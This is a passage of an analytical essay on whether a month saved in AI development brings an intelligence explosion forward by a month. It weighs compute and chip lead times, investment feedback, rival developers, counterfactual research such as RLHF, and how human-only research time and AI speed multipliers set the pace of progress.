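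The delays get longer if returns to computing power diminish, as the bend in the line might suggest. A time horizon of one week then comes 7 years late instead of 2. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

However, labour's effect is small only because staff numbers grow this slowly. In the same equation, a tenfold rise in research labour within a year would contribute almost five times as much as a 1.6-fold rise. If AI can replace researchers, labour could grow that fast, and the paper's estimated delays would be too long.

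Applied to the month-for-month claim, this model is a precise version of the view that progress returns to its trend. If developers get ahead of schedule through better algorithms, further ideas are harder to find, while experiments are no larger than they would have been, so the lead shrinks. In the long run it disappears, and computing power alone determines when AI reaches each milestone.

In the model, a month of algorithmic progress is worth less than a month of AI progress, because AI progress also comes from growth in training compute. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold, while training compute grew four- to fivefold. On the central estimate, algorithms supply a little under half of the combined growth. A research team that gets a month ahead in algorithms but has no extra chips is only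 about two weeks ahead in capability. If 40% of that lead survives to the endpoint, the team reaches the endpoint five or six days earlier.

### Growth in chips and the wait for new ones

The growth rate of outside inputs has changed a lot in a few years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

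Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Newer chips also run AI agents more efficiently, so the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. If a developer's effective hardware grows 4-fold a year, pass-through over two years falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

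That pace can't last long without large changes in the economy. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep the total growing 4-fold a year, companies would have to more than double their capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If growth slows instead, months saved in the slower period will count for more. For example, if hardware only doubles each year, pass-through over two years is 0.5.

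Lead times determine how soon the supply of chips can respond to developments in AI. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a developer can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately, but that buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's growth gave a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but accounting for longer lead times moved the date to about 2035.

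Some builders have been much quicker. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and by November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the largest sites were going from empty land to operation in under two years. Electricity is harder to speed up. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports that the wait for grid power rose from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more. In August 2026 Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* reported that the median US project took about 18 months from land clearing to completion, and that the average wait for one type of transformer was more than three years. One forecaster expected roughly 37 gigawatts of capacity to open in 2027, but about 20 of those had not reached land clearing.

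Most of the data centres that will be running in mid-2028 are therefore probably already under construction, or at least planned. Finishing an AI system a month early, in December 2026, will do little to change their number.

A single developer can still get more chips quickly by taking them from somebody else. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% that year, as one would expect if developers had more money to spend but supply could not keep up. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand.

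### Money that follows progress

So far $g$ has been a fixed schedule, but the boom in AI investment is largely a response to AI progress. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in a year. Stein-Perlman lists several such feedback loops. Better AI brings in revenue, investors and talented researchers, and it can generate useful training data. He concludes that labs are even less likely to catch up fully after a pause, because some of the money and people would not arrive during the pause.

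The history of computing suggests that better algorithms won't reduce spending on chips, even though they let developers do the same work with fewer of them. Epoch AI notes in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* that the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Yet spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000.

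Investors have also been willing to fund building before the revenue arrives. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme, much of it arranged before revenue jumped to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Google and the chip company Broadcom had agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stopped. Epoch concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing power.

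However, progress does not always affect investment straight away. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so investors have reason to build in stages and check the returns from each stage before committing to the next. If a new system comes out a month early, they may see the returns and order the next round of chips a month early. The chips then also arrive a month early, but only after the lead time.

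This is easy to add to the formula. Say that every month saved moves the schedule of outside inputs forward by $m$ months, beginning after a lead time $L$. For an endpoint later than $s + L$, and small changes,

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{g(s)}{g(t^*)} + m\left(1 - \frac{g(s+L)}{g(t^*)}\right)$$

If $L$ is zero and $m$ is 1, pass-through is exactly 1. In that case, everything that matters to research, including the chips, has moved forward by a month. The table gives some values for when hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and research speed is proportional to the square root of hardware.

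| Years from the saved month to the endpoint | Pass-through if the chip schedule is fixed | Pass-through if the schedule moves month for month after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

With a responsive schedule, pass-through is lowest when the endpoint is about as far away as the lead time. If the endpoint is much closer, few new chips arrive before it anyway. If it is much further away, investors have time to react, so most of the chips that matter also arrive earlier. An explosion two or three years after late 2026 would be close to the worst case for the month-for-month claim, at least if research depends on chips as strongly as the square root implies.

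Christiano's half-year estimate is consistent with this. If the endpoint is five years off and there is no lead time, pass-through is 0.5 when the other inputs move forward about 0.44 of a month for each month saved. He expected them to move less than AI itself, so he in effect assumed an $m$ below 1.

Pass-through exceeds 1 only if outside inputs move forward by more than the time saved. Suppose a product puts AI one month ahead and impresses investors so much that the chip schedule moves forward by three months after the two-year lead time. If the endpoint is five years away, pass-through is about 2.3. ChatGPT may be an example, since OpenAI already had similar models and the chat product required much less technical progress than the reaction to it might suggest. How far ChatGPT moved the chip schedule depends on how soon another product would have had the same effect, which nobody knows.

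Early progress can also make people more cautious. Stein-Perlman mentions that frightening capabilities might make developers less willing to build powerful systems or lead governments to restrict them. In that case $m$ is negative. If a system arrives a month early, two years before the endpoint, and alarms governments so much that they immediately set the chip schedule back by a month, pass-through is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. The endpoint then comes about six days later than it otherwise would.

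## Parallel work, rival developers and other routes

Even with all the chips and money they want, developers can save a month on one task and finish no earlier, because another task takes longer. Suppose a generation needs 8 months of research and a new data centre that takes 12 months to build, and the developers start both on the same day. They can't train the new system until both are finished. Leaving aside the training run itself, the step takes

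$$T = \max(8, 12) = 12 \text{ months}$$

If the researchers finish three months early, in month 5, they have to wait for the building, so the step still takes 12 months. If the builders finish five months early, in month 7, the research isn't ready until month 8, so the developers save only four months.

The critical path is the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. In this example, it is the building work until the builders have saved four months, and the research after that. Only time saved on the critical path shortens the step, by a month for each month saved. The researchers can lose four months without delaying the step, but a fifth lost month makes it a month longer.

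Savings on parallel tasks don't add up the way savings on successive steps do. Suppose research takes 8 months and construction, which starts at the same time, takes 12. Cutting one month from the research alone saves nothing, and cutting five months from the construction alone saves four, because the research still ends in month 8. Making both cuts saves five months, because both tasks then end in month 7. Faster research can therefore look useless until somebody speeds up the construction.

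Developers rarely know for certain which task will finish last. If research has a one-in-four chance of finishing last, a day saved on it brings the expected end of the step forward by about a quarter of a day. Researchers who finish early are also unlikely to sit idle, and might spend the spare months improving the design. The new system would then come out on the same day but be a better research assistant, which would recover some of the lost time saving at the next step.

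### A rival close behind

Suppose two developers work separately towards the endpoint. The leader would reach it in month 24 and the follower in month 27. We date the endpoint by the first arrival, so in this case it falls in month 24.

| Change | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | First arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 27 | 24 |
| Leader loses 5 months | 29 | 27 | 27 |
| Follower gains 2 months | 24 | 25 | 24 |
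| Follower gains 5 months | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| Both lose 5 months | 29 | 32 | 29 |

If the leader is three months ahead, delaying it by five months delays the first arrival by only three, a pass-through of 0.6, because the follower then arrives first. Speeding up the follower by two months doesn't change the date of the first arrival, because the leader is still ahead. Any time the leader saves brings that date forward by the same amount, but if only the leader slows down, the date moves back by at most the length of its lead.

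Real developers copy each other, which changes these numbers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader:

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + \delta G$$

Here $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research, $G$ is the gap in capability, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. With a starting gap of $G_0$, it catches up after

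$$\frac{1}{\delta} \ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right) \text{ months}$$

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because 81% of its early progress comes from copying. Nobody has measured that percentage. Gan calculated it from the two durations, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

If copying supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress in the two-developer example, a follower three months behind needs about six months to catch a halted leader. A leader that halts for five months is therefore still ahead when it restarts. It reaches the endpoint in month 29, a delay of the full five months instead of the three there would be without copying. Copying makes delaying the leader more effective because the follower also loses its main source of progress.

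A follower that catches up may still not reach the top level first. In one of Gan's cases, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower overtakes it, but the leader then restarts and reaches the top level first. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. A follower with stronger research of its own would be a more serious rival.

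Some evidence suggests that developers can now catch up using much less computing power. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier estimate, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, was about threefold a year. The higher figure may partly reflect a few early models that used far more computing power than they needed. It also covers only progress to a level that somebody else has already reached, so it doesn't show how fast a follower would advance with nobody ahead.

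In Gan's model, knowledge flows only from leader to follower, but leaders also read their rivals' papers. If the follower publishes a method that saves the leader a month, the endpoint can come a month sooner even if the follower never takes the lead. A leader may also speed up when it sees the gap closing. The zero in the table is therefore right only for a follower that keeps its results secret and doesn't prompt the leader to speed up.

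### Work that others would have done anyway

The same reasoning applies to a single discovery. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and some people in AI safety complained that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) answered that other methods worked nearly as well, and that as RLHF became more important it was also "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". On this argument, a contribution speeds up progress only by the time it would have taken somebody else to make it. He made a "wild" guess that his own work had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

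That waiting time is an upper limit, and most contributions save less. Suppose a tool makes research $m$ times as fast, and others would have built it $g$ months later. In those $g$ months the researchers do $mg$ months of work at the old speed instead of $g$. After that they would have had the tool anyway, so they keep only the extra work they have already done. At the new speed, this work would have taken

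$$\frac{(m-1)g}{m} = g\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) \text{ months}$$

A tool that speeds up research by 10%, built five months before anyone else would have built it, brings the intelligence explosion forward by about two weeks. A tool that doubles the speed of research, built equally early, brings it forward by two and a half months. Only a discovery without which all progress would stop brings it forward by the full five months. A tool that improves products but doesn't speed up research has no lasting effect on the date of the explosion, unless it brings in money or people.

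The argument in the comments on Christiano's post was mostly about money. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared, credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought in about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought people had simply not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He wanted to ask how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

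GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on investors without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT could have saved at most about 15 weeks. Habryka's estimate requires at least half of that saving to last until the endpoint, while Christiano's requires a quarter or less. But Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more, and the 15-week limit doesn't cover that effect.

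They also disagreed about whether anyone else would have developed RLHF. Habryka pointed out that the only other lab to have built a comparable system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He believed Microsoft had trained its Bing chatbot without RLHF, and that the chatbot behaved too badly to be a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly. If he was right, the chatbot's behavior is weak evidence of how well alternatives to RLHF could have worked.

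Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, written partly as a reply to Christiano, argued that research is not efficient enough to justify assuming that somebody else will soon have the same idea. Few people worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one researcher could go unused for a long time. That pressure is far greater in late 2026, which weakens the argument where language models are concerned, but not for approaches that few people are pursuing.

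*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) offers some support for Conjecture. Huang used citation patterns to estimate how much each of 36,113 papers submitted to a leading AI conference from 2017 to 2025 redirected later research. Reviewers' scores had almost no relation to this measure, and rejected papers did as well on it as accepted ones. If experts often fail to recognise an important idea when asked to judge it, others may be slow to take it up. However, Huang also notes that preprints spread ideas within months, and the measure leaves out influence on work outside the conference.

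Conjecture's other reply was that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses them in this way. Suppose three researchers would each independently make the same discovery, in months 10, 11 and 12, and nobody else would make it until month 24. If the first one gives up the work, the discovery comes a month later. If only the second or only the third gives it up, nothing changes. If all three do, it comes 14 months later, even though each can truthfully say that their own work makes little or no difference. Christiano's argument is therefore sound for one person's decision but can badly mislead a group whose members all rely on it.

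The opposite mistake, counting the same effect more than once, is also possible. One commenter gave the example of two founders who could not have started a company without each other. Each can claim the whole company as their own effect.

### A different kind of AI

Speeding up language models brings the endpoint closer only if they help to produce the system that reaches it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the human brain does, expects them to contribute little (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He doesn't believe that language models will ever become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. He expects somebody to discover a much more powerful learning method, probably within 5 to 25 years.

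Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. It appears to be a fairly uniform learning system, its design has to fit into a small genome, and it has produced farming, science and rockets without any redesign. Nobody yet knows how it works. Byrnes guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, superintelligence will be no more than about 30 person-years of research and two years away. A single gaming graphics card might be enough to train it. Researchers who test ideas on small models and publish them would then set the pace, rather than the companies with the largest data centres.

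If Byrnes is right, the language-model route is like a rival developer that never reaches the endpoint, so saving a month on the next language model has no direct effect on when the endpoint is reached. Slowing language models down might even backfire. Byrnes worries that researchers working on other methods could present themselves as allies of campaigners against language models and win support for their own approach, which Byrnes considers more dangerous.

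An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes accepts that valuable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years, but cites wheels on suitcases as an exception. A stronger objection is that the new method would probably arrive in pieces. Evolution built the brain through small changes that were each useful, so researchers might find partial versions first, combine them with language models and run them inefficiently in huge data centres. Progress on language models, and the chips bought for them, would then contribute directly to the new method. Byrnes replies that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so hardly anyone would notice it until it was nearly finished.

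Language models could also bring the other route forward indirectly. They attract money and students to AI, and some of those students will work on different methods. But they also draw researchers away from those methods, and competition gives companies a reason to stop publishing. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Money for chips would matter little if Byrnes is right about the graphics card.

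The most important indirect effect is probably that language models speed up research on the new method. Suppose they will eventually make this research $m$ times as fast as it is today. If somebody brings the whole sequence of language models forward by a month, the new method arrives $1 - 1/m$ months earlier, as with the tool that others would have built later. That is 5 days if the research ends up 20% faster, 15 days if twice as fast, and 27 days if ten times as fast.

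Byrnes puts language models in the same class as search engines and programming software, which suggests a figure near the low end. Events since he wrote in June 2025 suggest a higher one. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that people reported software vulnerabilities at a far higher rate in 2026 than in 2025. For two of the programs it examined, cURL and OpenSSL, most of the additional reports were marked as involving AI. The increase was generally smaller for more serious flaws. METR also finds that discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated. These findings make it harder to class language models with search engines, though neither shows that the models can invent a new way of learning.

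Byrnes considers the possibility that language models will discover the new method themselves. He doubts it, and says he may not care, because he is concerned with the world after the discovery. But it matters a great deal for the date of the endpoint. Suppose there is a 70% chance that language models lead directly to the endpoint, with a pass-through of 1, and a 30% chance that the new method gets there first. If language models make research on the new method only 20% faster, expected pass-through is 0.75. If they make it five times as fast, expected pass-through is 0.94, even though there is still a 30% chance that the system that reaches the endpoint is not a language model.

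## Why human research sets the pace before AI takes over the work

So far it has made little difference whether people or AI did the research in each step. But it affects how much a month of today's work is worth, because later systems may do the same work many times faster.

Humans have to do the research that leads to the first AI capable of doing AI research. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 essay from IEET, gives the example of an AI household servant, which might be generally intelligent enough to run a house but still be useless in an AI laboratory. Until an AI can work in the laboratory, the essay argues, there will be "just growth as usual", because research can go no faster than people can think.

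That version treats AI help as all or nothing, but systems that can't replace a researcher can already write a researcher's code. The constraint shows that each system has to be built by people and weaker systems. The further back we go, the less the weaker systems can contribute, so most of the early work, though not necessarily all of it, falls to people and is slow as a result.

### Human-only time and the speed multiplier

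Two quantities make this easier to discuss. The human-only time of a piece of research is how long it would take human researchers without AI help. The speed multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Dividing one by the other gives the calendar time:

$$\text{calendar time} = \frac{\text{human-only time}}{\text{speed multiplier}}$$

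Suppose reaching the endpoint takes three stages, each of which would take people 24 months without AI. People do the first stage without help, then AI makes the second four times as fast and the third 24 times as fast.

| Stage | Human-only time | Speed multiplier | Calendar time | Saved by removing one human-only month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 1 | 24 months | 1 month |
| 2 | 24 months | 4 | 6 months | about a week |
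| 3 | 24 months | 24 | 1 month | about a day |

The sequence takes 31 months. Stage 1 contains a third of the work but takes more than three quarters of the time. A discovery that saves a month of human work brings the endpoint forward by a month if it applies to stage 1, but by about a day if it applies to stage 3.

This is consistent with the month-for-month claim, which is about calendar months. A power cut that stops all research for a month delays the endpoint by a month in any stage, but in stage 3 far more work is lost, equal to 24 months of research by humans alone.

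### When later AI does most of the work

One objection is that human research would be negligible compared with what AI could do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers a single developer could run on its present chips if AI reached expert level and cost no more to run than it does today. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or 2 million if the estimate is ten times too high, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

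Forecasts of the remaining work look just as lopsided. In *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long humans alone would take to move between four successive milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, does the same for all of AI research. The third, a superintelligent AI researcher, is far better than any human at AI research, and the fourth, a superintelligence, is far better than any human at every cognitive task.

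| From | To | Human-only time | Speed multiplier at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

These are median guesses, and some are very rough. The 80% interval for the 95-year guess runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Taken at face value, the guesses add up to 118 years of human research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to complete in about a year. They estimated that all AI research up to roughly the first milestone would amount to about 10 years' work at the 2025 pace, so on these figures people will have done less than a tenth of the total.

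AI can only start on the 118 years of work when the first 10 are finished, so if people finish a month late, AI starts a month late. If stage 3 in the three-stage example needed 240 months of human-only time instead of 24, it would take 10 months with AI, and the endpoint would come in month 40 instead of month 31. Human work would then be a much smaller share of the total, but a month saved in stage 1 would still bring the endpoint forward by a month.

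The objection is right about work that nobody needs yet. Suppose six of the 24 months in stage 1 go into a tool that is useful only in stage 3. If the researchers leave the tool for later, stage 1 takes 18 months and stage 3 takes about a week longer, so the endpoint comes almost six months sooner. If the work would only make stage 3 easier, a month of human effort on it in stage 1 is justified only if it removes more than 24 months of human-only work from stage 3. Fast successors are therefore a good reason for people to concentrate on what the next system needs.

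### How much progress depends on people now

All this assumes that human research limits progress today. In a thought experiment, Chan and colleagues propose that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. They use this to suggest that a far larger or faster workforce could speed progress up a great deal.

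In an informal Twitter poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland collected, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the computing power. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times. If researchers thought ten times more slowly but kept the same chips, they would have ten times the computing power for the same amount of thinking. Based on the median answer, their research would run at roughly 12% to 20% of its present speed.

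Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that frontier researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work at 40% of their present speed. If so, researchers who thought ten times faster on the same chips would make progress about four times as fast. By these estimates, slowing people down tenfold cuts the pace by a factor of five to eight, while speeding them up tenfold raises it by a factor of four. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that people matter now more strongly than the claim that an explosion will follow.

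These figures cover only improvements in software. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to larger training runs. If those runs still happened on schedule, overall progress would at first fall only to 55–60% of its present rate. It would probably fall further, because slow staff would also take longer to set up the larger runs.

### A gradual handover

The three-stage example has sudden jumps in speed. In 2023, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra criticised a cruder two-phase picture in which people do all AI research and progress is steady, until a superintelligence takes over all the research and progress leaps ahead. Cotra thought this was too all-or-nothing because researchers were already giving small tasks to language models. When ChatGPT went down for six hours, one researcher Cotra knew put off coding until it came back.

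Cotra expected a repeating process instead. Researchers delegate whatever they usefully can to the current models, which makes the next models easier to build. Those models can handle harder tasks, so researchers delegate more, and the field speeds up with each round. Eventually AI does all the work, but progress may have become much faster well before then. Anyone who had assumed that people would do all the work should therefore expect the milestones sooner.

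At first this feedback is very weak. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement about 0.05% faster. If the staff also used Google's products to get to work, feed themselves and organise their thoughts, a 10% improvement in all of those products might make them nearly 10% more productive.

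Bostrom defines the crossover as the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from work that others do on it. If we count AI's contribution as whatever it adds to the human-only pace, the crossover comes at a speed multiplier of 2, where AI adds as much as people would have achieved alone.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's method puts numbers on a gradual handover. They define the speed multiplier by asking how many weeks of research without AI would equal one week with it, on the same computing power, and they let it rise exponentially between milestones. If it rises from $m_1$ to $m_2$, by the same percentage for each unit of work done, then $W$ years of human-only work take

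$$\frac{W}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}\left(\frac{1}{m_1} - \frac{1}{m_2}\right) \text{ years}$$

For the 19 years and the 95 years in their forecast, this gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, which match the medians of their simulation.

The same formula applies to the human stage when AI takes over the work gradually. Suppose 24 months of human-only work remain before the superhuman coder, and the multiplier rises from 1 to 5 as that work gets done. The work then takes about 12 months. Removing a month of human-only work saves a full month at the start, about two weeks at the halfway point, and six days just before the end.

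How long people set the pace depends heavily on how AI help grows, though. If it stays close to nothing until just before the milestone, the same work takes nearly 24 months. The *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), which replaced the older method, assumed much smaller speed-ups from systems short of a superhuman coder. A bug in the old calculation explained half of the difference, and the rest came from an interpolation that the forecasters now considered too optimistic. Together with a correction for diminishing returns, the smaller speed-ups pushed the forecast date for the superhuman coder about two years later.

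### The tasks that AI leaves to people

Even when AI does most of the work, the part that it can't do may hold up the rest. Suppose AI takes over a share $s$ of the work in a step and does it in no time. People do the remaining tasks at their old speed, and all the tasks have to follow one another. The step then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Research is twice as fast when AI does 50% of the work, 10 times as fast when it does 90%, and 100 times as fast when it does 99%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Each halving of the human share doubles the speed, so raising AI's share from 98% to 99% speeds up research by the same factor as raising it from 0% to 50%.

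If AI does its share $k$ times as fast as people, instead of instantly, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If coding is half the work of research and AI makes coding 100 times as fast, research goes 1.98 times as fast. Making the AI another thousand times faster at coding would add almost nothing.

The time saved by removing a month of work can depend on whether AI or people would have done it. In stage 3 of the earlier example, a multiplier of 24 might mean that AI does every task 24 times as fast. Or it might mean that AI does 23 of the 24 months' work instantly and people do the last one. In that case, removing a month of AI's work saves no time, while removing the month of human work saves a whole month. The average saving is still about a day per month of work, but this is misleading because it fits neither AI's work nor people's. If the only person who can approve an experiment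 is ill for a week, the endpoint comes a week later. While some tasks still need people, those people's time becomes more valuable as AI takes over everything else.

As AI wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a new bottleneck, and staff now have more ideas and tools than they can follow up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit further progress. But a bottleneck can also prompt people to automate the work causing it. Anthropic now has an AI reviewer read every proposed code change, and a retrospective test found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's chatbot website.

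Amdahl's law also shows that people are still needed after the crossover. When AI does nine tenths of the work instantly, research goes ten times as fast as it would with people alone, well past the multiplier of 2 that marks the crossover. But people still have to do the remaining tenth, and research stops if they don't.

### When AI can work around the missing tasks

The formula gives too low a speed-up if the human tasks can run alongside other work, because they may then not delay the result. It also does so if AI can reduce the need for the tasks it can't do. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help at carrying them out. If people spend half their time on each, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of two. But if the AI's choices let researchers learn three times as much from each experiment, they need only a third as many. Carrying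 them out then takes a sixth of the original total time instead of half, and research goes six times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for the superhuman coder relies on the same kind of substitution. They assume the superhuman coder speeds up coding about 100-fold, but people still have to choose the experiments, and the experiments still have to run on chips. Abundant coding labour can make up for some of this. Agents can check an experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it overnight and stop it once the result is clear. They can also redesign it to run on fewer chips, or get it ready so quickly that the company can give all its chips to one urgent project at a time. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a factor for each of these effects and multiplied them to get a speed-up of 5.8, though their final forecast was 5.

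There is good reason to distrust this calculation, because when Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same procedure for the superhuman AI researcher, they got a speed-up of 417, which they thought too high. They settled on 25, mostly from surveys. Perhaps the guesses overlap, so multiplying them counts some gains twice. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this result as a reason for a lower estimate for the coder. But their calculation for the coder also left out any help it would give with choosing experiments, which is a reason for a higher estimate.

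Substitution also has limits. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are. They also cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough leads to an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how tightly they would limit progress. Without such data, nobody can say whether the last 1% of the work, still done by humans, would cap the speed-up at 100-fold or hardly matter.

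### Which human contributions may last longest

Choosing what to work on is the strongest candidate for the part of research where people still set the pace. Anthropic thinks that people are still ahead of AI in research taste, the sense of what is worth studying, which findings are reliable and when to give up on an idea. The December 2025 update treats this as the second big skill to automate, after coding. Better taste appears to speed up research a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster their company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of about 3.25.

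OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced, but that share may understate their role in planning, because an important decision can take only a few words.

Anthropic gives three reasons why a lack of research taste may not hold AI back for long. First, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Second, even if AI never acquires good taste, each person can direct far more work than before. Third, taste may be a skill that AI lacks at first and later learns, as it did with explaining jokes.

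To test this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI's or the human's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat the human 64% of the time.

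The models did improve, but Anthropic says the comparison with people is unfair because it selected moments when the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So AI could already catch some researchers' mistakes in early 2026, but this doesn't show that it could have led the research. Choosing the next step in a session is also much easier than choosing a research programme for the next year.

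Human data may matter for less time. AI learned a lot from internet text and expert demonstrations, but Chan and colleagues doubt that people can produce useful demonstrations for a system better than they are. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from whether their own attempts succeed. AI research is partly like this, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Where nobody can check an answer quickly, people's judgements will probably remain useful for longer.

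Human approval is different because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A company or government could keep requiring human approval even after AI makes better decisions, or stop requiring it before then. Approval adds proportionally more delay as research speeds up. A two-week approval lengthens the 24-month stage in the example by about 2%, but the one-month stage by about 50%.

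### How to tell that people are no longer needed

Under the test in the December 2025 update, AI has automated a project's coding if the project could go as fast with AI and no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI. The test for taste is stricter, because AI has to choose as well as a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher.

Passing these tests would show that AI can replace people, but a project with both might still be faster than one with only AI. In that case, losing a month of human work would still cause some delay. To show that people no longer affect the pace at all, somebody would have to remove them from a project where AI is already at work and find that the project goes just as fast.

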